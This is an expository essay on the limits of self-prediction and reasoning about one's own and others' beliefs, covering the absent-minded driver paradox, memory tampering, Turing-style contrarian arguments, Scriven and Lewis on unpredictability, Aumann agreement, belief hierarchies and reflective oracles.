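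### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the best-known case. A driver sits in a bar planning her way home. If she leaves the highway at the first exit, she reaches a disastrous area, worth 0 to her. The second exit leads home and is worth 4. If she takes neither, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and she knows that when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

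She is therefore in the same memory state at both exits. This grouping is unsafe because she should continue at the first exit and turn off at the second. One more bit of memory, recording whether she had passed an exit, would get her home every time. Without it, any definite plan has her do the same thing at both exits, so "turn off" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1.

She can do better by choosing at random. If she continues with probability p whenever she reaches an exit, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². Her average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

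Now suppose that she adopts this plan and comes to an exit. In three typical trips she reaches the first exit three times and the second twice, so Piccione and Rubinstein give her a probability of 3/5 of being at the first. She considers changing p to some new value q, for this exit and any later one. Her expected payoff is then

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

If she keeps to 2/3, she expects 1.6, but if she switches to 1/3, she expects 1.8. She seems to have a reason to change her plan, although she has learned nothing new, since she already knew in the bar that she would reach an exit.

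She also can't switch to 1/3, because a driver who habitually did so would reach the second exit less often and would have to revise her estimate of 3/5. The only value she would not revise by this reasoning is p = 4/9, which earns about 1.19 per trip, less than the 4/3 from her original plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein also considered dividing each trip's probability equally among the exits reached on it. The chance of being at the first exit is then 2/3 instead of 3/5, but the conflict remains.

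Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there was any inconsistency. In their view, the driver at an exit decides only what to do there and must take her behaviour at the other exit as given. If she would continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, turning off now gives her an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives her 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan.

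In their reply to this and other comments, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) asked why the driver should think that changing her mind now is no evidence of what she will do in identical circumstances later. They considered both assumptions reasonable and refused to call either the only correct one. In their original paper, though, they had no doubt that committing to the plan made in the bar was right.

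They also pointed to a possible source of the trouble. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of decision, the possible states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. But whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what she did at the first. The bookkeeper's states can also depend on what she does. If she checks her totals only when she feels unsure, her rule for checking affects how likely she is to be looking at an unchecked page.

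The driver works with only two exits and one probability, so none of her difficulty comes from having too many brain states to describe. Economists disagree about what she should do at an exit, but they agree on all the arithmetic.

### How can she know what to ignore?

One objection to the reply from relevant classes is that the bookkeeper may have to examine a trillion differences before she can know that they are irrelevant. If she does, she needs the descriptions she was trying to avoid.

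Sometimes she can prove that a difference is irrelevant without looking at any particular state, just as she could prove that flipping one bit changes an even number of 1s to an odd number. Suppose she reads the rules by which she adds and finds that they use only four of her 40 bits. If she can also show that the other 36 never alter those four while she is adding, which is the lumpability requirement again, then the 36 can't affect the sum. She therefore needs at most sixteen classes, each containing about 69 billion states.

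People rarely have access to their own rules, so the bookkeeper will usually have to rely on her record. Suppose a colleague has checked 500 of her totals and found 20 errors among the 100 she did when tired and 8 among the other 400. That gives her error rates of 20% when tired, 2% otherwise and 5.6% overall, without any knowledge of her neurons. But the record does not prove that nothing else matters. It would look the same whether her tiredness came from hunger or from lack of sleep, and she would discover the difference only when her predictions after the second tea break turned out too hopeful.

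She can allow for this by adding a class for whatever she has overlooked. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that something outside her existing classes is affecting her, and that half her totals would then be wrong, her chance of error becomes 0.95 × 0.056 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 7.8%. This requires two more numbers and is much like Hanson's correction for average bias.

The objector is right that the 5% is a guess. An ideal reasoner would have derived the figure from the full set of possibilities. But an error in the guess would change her decision only if it were large. Checking the total was worthwhile at 5.6% and still is at 7.8%. It would stop being worthwhile only below 3.3%, where the expected loss is less than the one minute that checking takes.

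### If something has altered her memory

All these calculations rely on numbers she remembers. She may seem to remember that she is rested and that she makes few mistakes when rested, but someone could have put both beliefs in her memory.

A small chance of this makes little difference. Suppose her record of how she feels is otherwise accurate, but with some probability an outside influence has set it to "rested" regardless. She adds this possibility to her classes. If its probability is 1% and the record reads "rested", her chance of being tired is 0.002/0.802, or 0.25%, and her chance of error rises only from 2% to 2.04%. If the probability is one half, her chance of error is 4%. If the record always reads "rested", it gives her no information, and her chance of error returns to 5.6%.

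This works as long as the tampering leaves alone her estimate of how likely tampering is. The agents that Orseau and Ring studied have no protected estimate, because their whole memory can be changed. If such an agent acts by a fixed rule, it can test its memory in one way, by working out what it would have done at each point in its remembered history and comparing that with what it remembers doing. If the two differ, the history is false.

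A careful deceiver can pass the test by letting the agent act for a while, deleting the latter part of the record, changing the last remaining observation, and letting the agent continue from there. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have taken, and the deceiver can repeat the process. A reliable watch would reveal the missing time, but Orseau and Ring argue that even with one, agents that seek reward or accurate predictions can be fooled an unlimited number of times, because in some environments their behaviour becomes regular enough to forge. An agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to predict, and they think a deceiver could fool it only a finite number of times. They offer arguments for these claims about particular agents, but not full proofs.

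Their example of an agent that does better by acting at random resembles the driver's case. The environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same contents, and rewards it only when its action differs from its second one. A deterministic agent does the same thing every time and earns nothing. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns the reward half the time.

Orseau and Ring also asked what an agent should believe if it knows that its memory may have changed and does not know how much time has passed. They propose weighting each possible environment by how often it would produce the agent's current memory, with earlier occurrences counting more so that the total stays finite. When the agent's own actions matter, this could lead to a regress, because to choose well now the agent must work out what it will do next, but at the next step it will not remember the present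 and will have to work out what it did now. They avoid the regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent might have taken. They suspect that there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

More memory would not solve the problem, since the agents had unlimited computing power and could still be deceived. It would help the bookkeeper to have a record that the same influence could not affect, such as her colleague's list of the totals she got wrong.

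## Predicting one's own next answer

When the bookkeeper finishes a page, she can check it (1) or file it unchecked (0). Suppose she must first write down which she will do, and then always does the opposite.

| She writes | She does | Was she right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

She can't write a correct prediction. Spare capacity would not help, because the prediction is only one bit. Grouping the possibilities into relevant classes would not help either, because there are only two and she needs to tell them apart.

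She may still know what she will do. Once she has written 0, she can infer from her habit that she will check the page, though she will file it if she changes the note to 1. The objector can rule this out by making her act depend on what she believes instead of what she writes. If she is sure that she will check the page, she files it, and if she is sure that she will file it, she checks it. She then can't be both sure and right about what she will do.

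The argument assumes that she finishes the prediction before she acts and can see it when she acts. If she has written nothing by the time she must act, she has nothing to contradict and must use some other rule. If a colleague makes the prediction and hides it, she can contradict it only by luck.

*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) describes such a case. A machine scans the flat of a cook called John during the night, and a computer locked in a safe simulates him to predict what he will make for breakfast. If the simulation is exact and his world is deterministic, the prediction will be correct even if John hates being predictable, because he can't see it in time to make something else.

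### The contrarian in Turing's proof

Turing's halting theorem has the same structure, with "stop" and "run for ever" in place of the bookkeeper's two acts.

1. Suppose that a program H can take any program and any input, and always finishes with a correct answer to whether that program will stop on that input.
2. Build a program D that takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P would do if it received its own text.
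3. If H's answer is that P would stop, D runs for ever. If H's answer is that P would run for ever, D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. H's answer is then a prediction of what D is about to do, and D does the opposite. H is wrong, so no such program can exist.

Both assumptions about the bookkeeper reappear here. H always finishes, so D always receives a prediction before it has to act. D has access to the prediction because it contains a copy of H. Programmers can always copy one program into another, whereas a person may have no access to someone else's predictions.

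The proof builds a different D for each proposed H, rather than a single program that defeats every predictor. Suppose H is a real program, which makes mistakes, and it outputs "stops" for D. Then D runs for ever, and a second predictor could predict this correctly. The second predictor would fail on its own version of D, which a third could predict correctly, and so on.

Turing's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, but the contrarian needs hardly any. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a version of the argument that does not depend on the laws of physics. It treats observing, predicting and remembering as tasks for one kind of device. Someone sets up the device with a question, and it later gives an answer. Wolpert proves limits on what any such device can get right.

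A single question shows the simplest limit. At noon, someone asks the bookkeeper, "Will your answer at one o'clock be 'no'?" If she answers "yes", she is wrong, because her answer was not "no". If she answers "no", she is also wrong, because her answer was "no". Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), names results of this kind after Pierre-Simon Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the present exactly and can calculate the whole future. The limits hold even if the universe has finitely many possible states, and even if the device can compute things that no Turing machine can.

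Two agents predicting each other's answers also sometimes cannot both be right. Suppose Ann must say whether Bob will answer "yes", and Bob must say whether Ann will answer "no". If both are right, Ann's answer must be both the same as Bob's and the opposite of it, which is impossible. Wolpert proves that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", his counterpart to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

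Unlike Turing's theorem, these results apply to the bookkeeper, but they limit her very little. She can answer questions about other things, and her colleague can predict what she will say at one o'clock. She may even know what she will say but be unable to express it as a correct answer to the question. Wolpert claims only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

### Popper and MacKay

In a two-part article in 1950, Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot predict all its own future states, even in a world governed by classical physics. To make such a prediction, the machine needs a description of its present state, but because it is itself a physical system, taking in that description changes its state. The calculation changes it further, so the machine would have to predict the effects of its own predicting. According to Takács, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction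 from Gödel's work. A London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, Popper's later book on the subject, called it reasonable to hold that no calculator can predict its own future.

The argument works if "all" is taken literally. A machine can predict some of its future states, as when it is about to erase its memory and leave a row of zeros. But Popper needed only one failure, because he was arguing against the doctrine that someone inside the world could in principle predict every event in it. Rummens and Cuypers call this embedded predictability and credit Popper with a similar distinction between it and determinism.

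The argument does not rule out determinism. An engineer could build a lamp that shows green whenever someone enters the prediction "red", and red whenever someone enters "green". The lamp would follow fixed laws, yet nobody could enter a correct prediction. Takács concludes that an omniscient predictor could not exist "even in a Platonic sense". This does not follow from the lamp or from the contrarian, since a predictor that kept its predictions secret could be right about both.

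In 1960, Donald MacKay argued that a description of a person's brain may be true only as long as that person does not believe it. Two bits are enough to show why. The first is 1 when the bookkeeper accepts her colleague's description of her brain, and the second is 1 when she is going to check the page.

1. She has not seen the description and is going to check the page, so her state is 01. Her colleague correctly writes "01".
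2. If she accepts this, her first bit changes to 1. Her state is now 11, and the description is false.
3. Her colleague could write "11" instead, which would become true if she accepted it. But until then it is false, and she makes no mistake by rejecting it.

So there is no complete description that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. This is correct, but it tells us little about her choice. The second bit was 1 throughout, so "She is going to check the page" is true whether or not she accepts it. The reply from relevant classes works here because she can ignore the bit that her belief changes. It fails only if accepting the prediction also changes what she does, as it would for a contrarian.

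MacKay also denied that a single true account was possible. But in the example, "01" is such an account until she reads it, and her colleague can go on believing it until then.

### Scriven's secret predictions

People can defy a prediction they have heard. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable even when the predictor keeps the prediction secret. His example is a "contrapredictive", a person who cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. Suppose tea is worth 10 to her, coffee is worth 7, and proving the predictor wrong adds 4. If the predictor expects her to choose tea, coffee is worth 11 to her, so she chooses coffee.

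Such a person could toss a coin, but she would then surprise the predictor only half the time. Scriven thinks she can do better by working out the prediction herself.

1. The predictor has true information about her and infers her choice from it.
2. She can choose either drink, and most wants to prove the predictor wrong.
3. She knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before she has to choose.
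4. Suppose it follows that she will choose tea. She works this out too, and chooses coffee.
5. The information therefore implied something false, so it was not all true, which contradicts step 1. Hence true information about her implies no prediction at all.

The predictor cannot succeed by expecting her to do the opposite and reversing the prediction, because she would duplicate the reversal too. She contradicts the final prediction, however many times the predictor reverses it.

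Scriven also answers the complaint that a person we fully understood would have to do what we predicted. He has someone guess aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, then turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching what that predictor would have said. After ten rounds, he has defied every guess, and the chance that none of them matched the predictor's answer is 1 in 1,024.

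He admits that someone may predict her successfully if she doesn't know what information they have. He also admits that with two drinks to choose from, she can be sure of defeating only one predictor, because if one predicts tea and another predicts coffee, one of them must be right.

### Does each of them have time to finish?

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied the following year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, arguing that the proof depends on a hidden premise about how much each side can calculate. The predictor must have time to finish, or the failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. The person avoiding prediction must also have time to duplicate the prediction, or she can't contradict it. But each has to take account of the other's calculation, so the more one calculates, the more time the other needs.

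Suppose, for illustration, that each needs ten more steps than the other has available.

| Predictor's steps | Avoider's steps | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | Only the predictor, who needs 60 |
| 100 | 200 | Only the avoider, who needs 110 |
| 100 | 105 | Neither, since they need 115 and 110 |

No pair of numbers lets both finish, because each number would have to be at least ten greater than the other. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept the assumption that such a pair exists, which they call the Compatibility Premise. They think the premise is easy to miss because "both can in principle do enough" is ambiguous. It can mean that each can outdo any given opponent, which they accept, or that the two can outdo each other at the same time, which is the premise.

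Lewis and Richardson argue that Scriven cannot avoid the problem by giving the avoider unlimited time, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If the premise is false, each would wait for the other and neither would ever stop. They grant that an avoider may have any finite amount of time, however long, but not that she could calculate endlessly.

Their reply succeeds against Scriven's conclusion, which requires a single avoider whom no predictor can predict. Scriven did not show that there is one. In a note they concede the weaker claim that for any predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, as in Turing's proof.

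The reply does not help the bookkeeper who has to predict herself. Lewis and Richardson's avoider needs time to reconstruct someone else's prediction, but the bookkeeper has her own prediction in memory as soon as she makes it and can contradict it in one step. Her failure is therefore not due to a shortage of time. Her act is still predictable, since a colleague who sees her write 0 can predict that she will check the page.

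### Is deciding always the fastest way to find out?

Even people who are not contrarians may be unable to foresee a decision without working through it. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined. He first applies the halting proof to "deciders", programs that answer yes, answer no or never answer. Since real decisions have deadlines, he then gives a time-limited version of the proof, based on a method from Hartmanis and Stearns (1965).

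The argument is the same as for the space hierarchy theorem, but with a limit on time instead of memory. The limit grows with the lengths of the decider's description and the question, and failing to answer in time counts as "no". If a general predictor could always answer within the limit, a decider could use it to predict its own answer and then give the opposite one, also within the limit. The prediction would then be wrong, so a general predictor must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts.

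This proof is sound in outline, but Lloyd's summary claims more than it proves. He writes that a time-limited decider able to run any program takes longer to simulate her decision than to make it, and that nobody can short-cut the process. The theorem shows only that a predictor that must handle all deciders is *sometimes* slower than the decider, which doesn't establish either claim for every decision. If a program counts to a million and then answers "yes", for example, anyone can predict the answer by reading its last line.

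Lloyd gives a counterexample from his own life. In an extract from his 2006 book, he recalls that he used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order, and he could have known it too from his past orders, without working through the menu. If the bookkeeper has checked 95 of her last 100 pages, she can likewise predict that she will probably check the next one.

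In his test, Lloyd asks people whether they make decisions, whether they do so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether they can at least partly model themselves, and whether they can predict their own decisions. He writes that anyone who answers "yes" to all four is lying. That is fair only if the last question refers to *all* their decisions.

The same book claims that our behaviour becomes provably unpredictable when we reason step by step, like a computer. A reader quoted the passage in the comments to Aaronson (2015), *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. Aaronson replied that some computations are trivial to predict, and that a computer can make arbitrarily irrational decisions if someone programs it to. He added that ill-defined problems are no easier just because some well-defined ones provably take a long time.

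Krumm and Müller's work might support a stronger claim than Lloyd's theorem does. They conjecture that a machine able to run any program can usually reproduce another program's output only by some form of step-by-step simulation, even with unlimited time. If so, short cuts would exist but be rare. They could not settle the conjecture. They also argue that speed is irrelevant to free will, since John is equally free whether the computer in the safe finishes before or after breakfast. But speed does matter for self-prediction, because John no longer needs a prediction once he has cooked.

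### Can an agent know how far ahead it can predict?

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions are accurate only up to some horizon. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no consistent reasoner can compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

The paper gives a formula for a prediction horizon, T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε)), where ε is the initial error, δ the largest acceptable error, λ the rate of growth and C a constant. An agent that knows these values can calculate the horizon. Suppose an error of 1 unit doubles every day and anything up to 1,000 units is acceptable. The error is 512 units after nine days and 1,024 after ten, so predictions are good for nine days.

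Ganguly's proof sketch does not show that the general problem is unsolvable. It says only that checking the predictor at every future time "relates to the halting problem". To prove the claim, Ganguly would have to show how an agent could use a computed horizon to decide whether any given program halts, and the sketch does not do this. It also cites Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove its own consistency. But a claim that errors remain small is not a claim of consistency, and formal systems prove many claims about infinitely many cases.

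A proper proof may be possible using environments that behave simply until a hidden program halts. An agent would then have to solve the halting problem to know how long its predictions would stay correct. This would limit what agents can know about arbitrary environments, but the proof would not depend on self-prediction. If the agent and its environment are both finite and follow fixed rules, how long the predictions stay correct is decidable in principle, as halting is for a machine with limited memory.

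### Predictions that come true when announced

The contrarian follows one of four possible rules for responding to a one-bit prediction.

| Rule | Act after writing 0 | Act after writing 1 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always file | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do what she wrote | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

A correct prediction is a fixed point of the rule, a value that the rule returns unchanged. Three of the four rules have at least one. If someone picks a rule at random, the chance that it has no fixed point is (1 − 1/n)^n for n acts, which rises from 25% for two acts to about 35% for ten and never exceeds 37%. People's habits are not random rules, but the calculation shows that a correct self-prediction can exist even when the prediction affects the act.

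Under the third rule, either prediction is self-fulfilling. The standard example, which the sociologist Robert Merton gave in 1948, is a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it will fail. If they had believed it was safe, that would have come true as well. A bookkeeper who always does what she has written cannot use her rule to find out which act to predict, because she in effect decides the act by writing the note.

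Some philosophers would excuse the contrarian from predicting her choice while she is making it. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that a person choosing between options should not assign a probability to each, though she should be certain that she will take one of them. This would spare the contrarian an impossible task, but it gives up the ideal of a reasoner who assigns a probability to everything. It also doesn't help if her colleague wants to tell her today how likely she is to check a page tomorrow.

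Her colleague may still be able to announce a correct probability that she will check. Suppose that when he announces probability p, she checks with probability 0.9 − 0.6p, so a higher announced probability makes her less likely to check.

| Announced probability | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

The announcement is correct if p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. He doesn't need many digits either. If he announces 0.56, the resulting probability is 0.564, so the announcement is correct to the nearest hundredth, and seven bits are enough to store it.

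In 1954, Herbert Simon used fixed points to show that public election forecasts can be correct even when people react to them, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for social predictions more generally. For a single probability, the argument uses a graph of the resulting probability against the announced one. When the announced probability is 0, the result can't be below 0, and when it is 1, the result can't be above 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

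Scriven objected that real responses to a forecast can jump. Suppose 55% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, 10% of the electorate, will desert him if he is forecast to win. He then gets 45% if the forecast is above 50% and 55% otherwise, so no forecast of his share is correct. If only 3% of the electorate would desert him, a forecast of 52% would come true. Scriven added that the forecaster must know how people would have voted without a forecast and how they respond to one. A rich enough voter could buy the same information and vote to make the forecast wrong.

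A strict contrarian's response also jumps. Suppose she checks the page if her colleague announces a probability of 0.5 or less that she will, and files it otherwise. If he announces 0, she checks it, and if he announces 1, she files it. No announcement in between is correct either, because the actual probability is always 0 or 1. But if she tosses a fair coin whenever he announces exactly 0.5, that announcement is correct. Randomised oracles, imaginary devices that answer some questions by chance, avoid the contradiction in the same way.

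## State spaces that contain the agents' own beliefs

The bookkeeper may also want to know how much to trust her colleague's opinion of her total. That depends on what he knows, including some things about her. Theories of rational belief usually handle this by including what people know and believe in the state of the world.

### Information partitions and common knowledge

Take the four states in the bookkeeper's original table. Suppose she can feel whether she is tired, and her colleague has seen from the page whether she dropped a digit.

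| Person | Groups of states that this person cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| Colleague | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |

Each row is an *information partition*, a division of the possible states of the world into groups whose members an agent cannot tell apart. The state determines what each person knows. In state 11, she knows only that the state is 10 or 11, and he knows only that it is 01 or 11.

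A fact is *common knowledge* if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* finds such facts by pooling the groups from both partitions and merging any that overlap until none do. Here {00, 01} overlaps with {00, 10}, which overlaps with {10, 11}, so all four states end up in one group. So far, only facts that are true in all four states are common knowledge.

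Suppose the state is 11, and they discuss whether exactly one thing has gone wrong, which is true in 01 and 10. She puts the probability at 0.12/0.20, or 60%, and he puts it at 0.04/0.12, or 33%. When she says "60%", he can tell that she is tired, because if she were rested she would have said 5%. Her tiredness is now common knowledge. He also knows about the dropped digit, so he replies "0%". She infers the dropped digit from his reply and revises her own figure to 0%.

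Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree once their opinions are common knowledge. Aaronson gave a short proof in his 2015 talk. Within the merged group that contains the true state, the first person's opinion must be the same in each of her own groups, or it would not be common knowledge. Her opinion therefore equals the probability for the merged group as a whole. The same is true of the second person's opinion, so the two are equal.

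He could interpret her "60%" only because he knew what she would have said if she had been rested, so each has to know the other's partition. Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) that they can know it because the state of the world includes their mental states. Someone who knows what a given state is like therefore knows what each person in it can tell apart.

### Beliefs about someone who has beliefs about you

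If agent A has beliefs about everything in agent B's head, and B has beliefs about A, then A seems to need beliefs about itself. A commenter on an online forum called this impossible for a Bayesian, and also described the usual solution. All the agents use one set of possible worlds, and each world includes every agent's memory state. A's beliefs about B's beliefs then follow from A's beliefs about the worlds. The agents must settle beforehand which memory states are possible.

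"Impossible" is too strong, since the bookkeeper's first table assigned probabilities to her own states. But the common set of worlds can be large. For two agents with ten bits of memory each, in surroundings that take another ten bits to describe, the set contains 2^30 worlds, or about a billion.

The set might seem infinite, because it has to cover the outside facts, what the agents know about those facts, what they know about that knowledge, and so on. Aaronson answers in the 2004 paper that brains store finitely many bits, so most of these combinations are not possible. He then raises the storage objection to his own answer and relates it to the diagonal arguments of Gödel and Turing.

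So the objection and its two replies do have a common source. Aaronson leaves the objection unresolved but makes three remarks. The first combines the replies from spare capacity and relevant classes. The second is that his sampling method, described below, reduces the number of brain states the agents have to consider. The third is that the levels of knowledge about knowledge probably run out quickly. For example, Alice may have little idea what shaped Bob's opinions about the world, but a good idea what shaped any opinions he has about her opinions of his.

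The last remark has some mathematical support. If there are N worlds, each new level of knowledge about knowledge either distinguishes worlds that earlier levels did not or adds nothing, and once one level adds nothing, neither do later ones. So at most N − 1 levels can matter, which is three for the bookkeeper's four states but up to a billion for the larger example. People seem to stop much sooner. In his talk, Aaronson puts the limit of reliable reasoning at three or four levels. He mentions a game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Perfect reasoners with common knowledge of their rationality would all pick 0, but the best guess against ordinary players is about 20.

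### Types

In 1967 and 1968 the economist John Harsanyi published a way to describe all the levels at once. Each player has one of several *types*, and each type comes with probabilities for the outside facts and for the other player's type. Suppose the outside fact is whether the bookkeeper's total is right, and that under each type's probabilities this fact is independent of the other player's type.

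| Type | Probability that the total is right | Probability for the other's type |
|---|---|---|
| She is confident | 0.9 | 0.8 that he is trusting |
| She is doubtful | 0.5 | 0.3 that he is trusting |
| He is trusting | 0.9 | 0.9 that she is confident |
| He is suspicious | 0.4 | 0.5 that she is confident |

If she is confident, she expects his probability that the total is right to be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. She expects him to expect her probability to be about 0.83. These calculations can go on forever, but all come from the eight numbers in the table, which take 56 bits to store. An infinite series of beliefs about beliefs therefore need not take infinite memory.

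But a model with only two types for each agent leaves out nearly every opinion she might have had. In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a space that contains all of them.

1. Start with every way to assign probabilities to the outside facts.
2. Add every way to assign joint probabilities to the outside facts and the other player's beliefs at step 1.
3. Continue in this way through every finite level.
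4. Keep only the series in which each level agrees with the levels below it, and in which each player is certain that the other's series does too, and so on.

Each remaining series corresponds to exactly one assignment of probabilities to the outside facts and the other player's series, and every such assignment corresponds to a series. The series can therefore serve as types, and no further level of beliefs is needed.

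This does not contradict the diagonal argument against believing every proposition about one's own state, because a type assigns probabilities only to sets that are regular enough to measure. There are at most as many such assignments as real numbers, but far more arbitrary sets of types.

The complete space is far too large for a brain. Even if the bookkeeper rounds every probability to the nearest hundredth, an arbitrary first-level belief about one yes-or-no question takes 7 bits to store. A second-level belief assigns probabilities to 202 combinations of the answer and his first-level belief, which takes about 272 bits. A third-level belief takes about 27,000 bits. She can hold a high-level belief only if it can be derived from a shorter description, as the beliefs in the table of types can.

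### A belief that one of them cannot have

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published an impossibility theorem about such models in 2006. They use "assumption" in a special sense, for the strongest thing that a person believes, which implies everything else the person believes. Their paradox is the following sentence:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

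Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- Suppose she does. She thinks his assumption is that she believes exactly this. By her own lights, then, his assumption is right, so she does not believe that it is wrong.
- Suppose she does not. She thinks his assumption is that she does. By her own lights his assumption is therefore wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong.

Either answer implies its opposite, so Ann cannot have the belief that the sentence describes. A model with two states for each person shows where this belief is missing.

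| State | What this person assumes |
|---|---|
| Ann 1 | Bob is in state 1 |
| Ann 2 | Bob is in state 1 |
| Bob 1 | Ann is in state 1 |
| Bob 2 | Ann is in state 2 |

In both her states, Ann thinks Bob assumes that she is in state 1. So she believes his assumption is right when she is in state 1 and wrong when she is in state 2. The sentence "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" is therefore true exactly when she is in state 2. In his own state 2, Bob assumes that she is in state 2, but Ann never believes that he is in that state. If we changed the model so that she believed it in her own state 2, she would think his assumption was right, and the sentence would no longer be true of her.

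In a finite model, the earlier counting argument shows that some set of states is never assumed, because there are more sets of states than states in which to assume them. Adding states to one person gives the other more sets to assume, and both can cover every set only if each has a single state. Brandenburger and Keisler proved a stronger result, which also applies to infinite models. In an infinite model, the statements that people can write in ordinary logic, with "not", "and", "every" and "some", may be few enough for each to have a state in which somebody assumes it. Even so, there is always at least one that a player can think about but never assume.

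Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet found a different obstacle in 1998. They proved that when knowledge is represented by information partitions, without probabilities, no single space contains every possible way for people to know things about each other's knowledge. In this case, the finite levels do not settle everything. Suppose that, for every number n, Ann thinks it possible that a fact is known to at least n levels. She still might or might not think it possible that the fact is common knowledge. Probabilities would settle the question. If her probability for at least n levels is 0.3 + 0.7/2^n, then her probability for common knowledge is the limit, 0.3.

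| How the model represents belief | Does one space contain every possibility? |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, for sets regular enough to measure | Yes (Mertens and Zamir) |
| Exact assumptions, for every statement in ordinary logic | No (Brandenburger and Keisler) |
| Knowledge, through information partitions | No (Heifetz and Samet) |

The positive result therefore requires that beliefs be probabilities that behave well in the limit, and that players need beliefs only about measurable sets. The nearest thing to an assumption in Mertens and Zamir's space is the smallest closed set (one that includes its boundary) to which a type gives probability 1. If a statement describes a closed set, its negation can describe a set that is not closed, and no type has that set as its assumption. Complete models also exist for exact assumptions if the language is weak enough, for instance if it lacks "not".

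### Players who are programs

None of these models explains how a player works out what the other will do. In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore imagined players that are Turing machines and exchange full descriptions of themselves before the game. He concluded that such a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing (quoted in Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, *Reflective Oracles*, 2015).

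Fallenstein and her co-authors illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. If each runs the other's program to predict its choice, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever chooses. Nor could both predict correctly by some other means, because the first would then always match the second's choice, while the second would always choose the opposite of the first's.

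A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt, would not help. A machine with one can predict ordinary programs, but not another machine with the same device. MIRI's essay describes the result as a hierarchy of ever stronger machines, none of which can predict machines of its own kind. The problem also arises outside games. Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, traces it to the ideal of a perfect Bayesian, who is supposed to know everything that happens in each possible world, including her own actions.

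A *reflective oracle* can answer questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability greater than a given p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the true probability is greater than p and "no" if it is less. If the true probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule deals with the contrarian, a machine that asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

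- If q is less than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer "yes" and q must be 1.
- If q is more than 1/2, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer "no" and q must be 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, the machine outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle may answer at random, as it does.

Only the last case is consistent. The machine can also ask about other values of p to narrow down its own probability. Each question halves the range, so ten questions locate it to within about a thousandth. But the machine can't use the answers to do something they rule out.

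The same rule determines how the players choose in matching pennies. If the second player chooses heads with probability h, the first wants heads when h is above 1/2 and tails when it is below. The second wants the opposite of whatever the first is more likely to choose. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle exists and that players who use one always play a Nash equilibrium. Their existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem, as did the argument about self-fulfilling announcements.

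Such players know each other's behavior but are not especially cooperative. Fallenstein confirmed in a comment that two of them would betray each other in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

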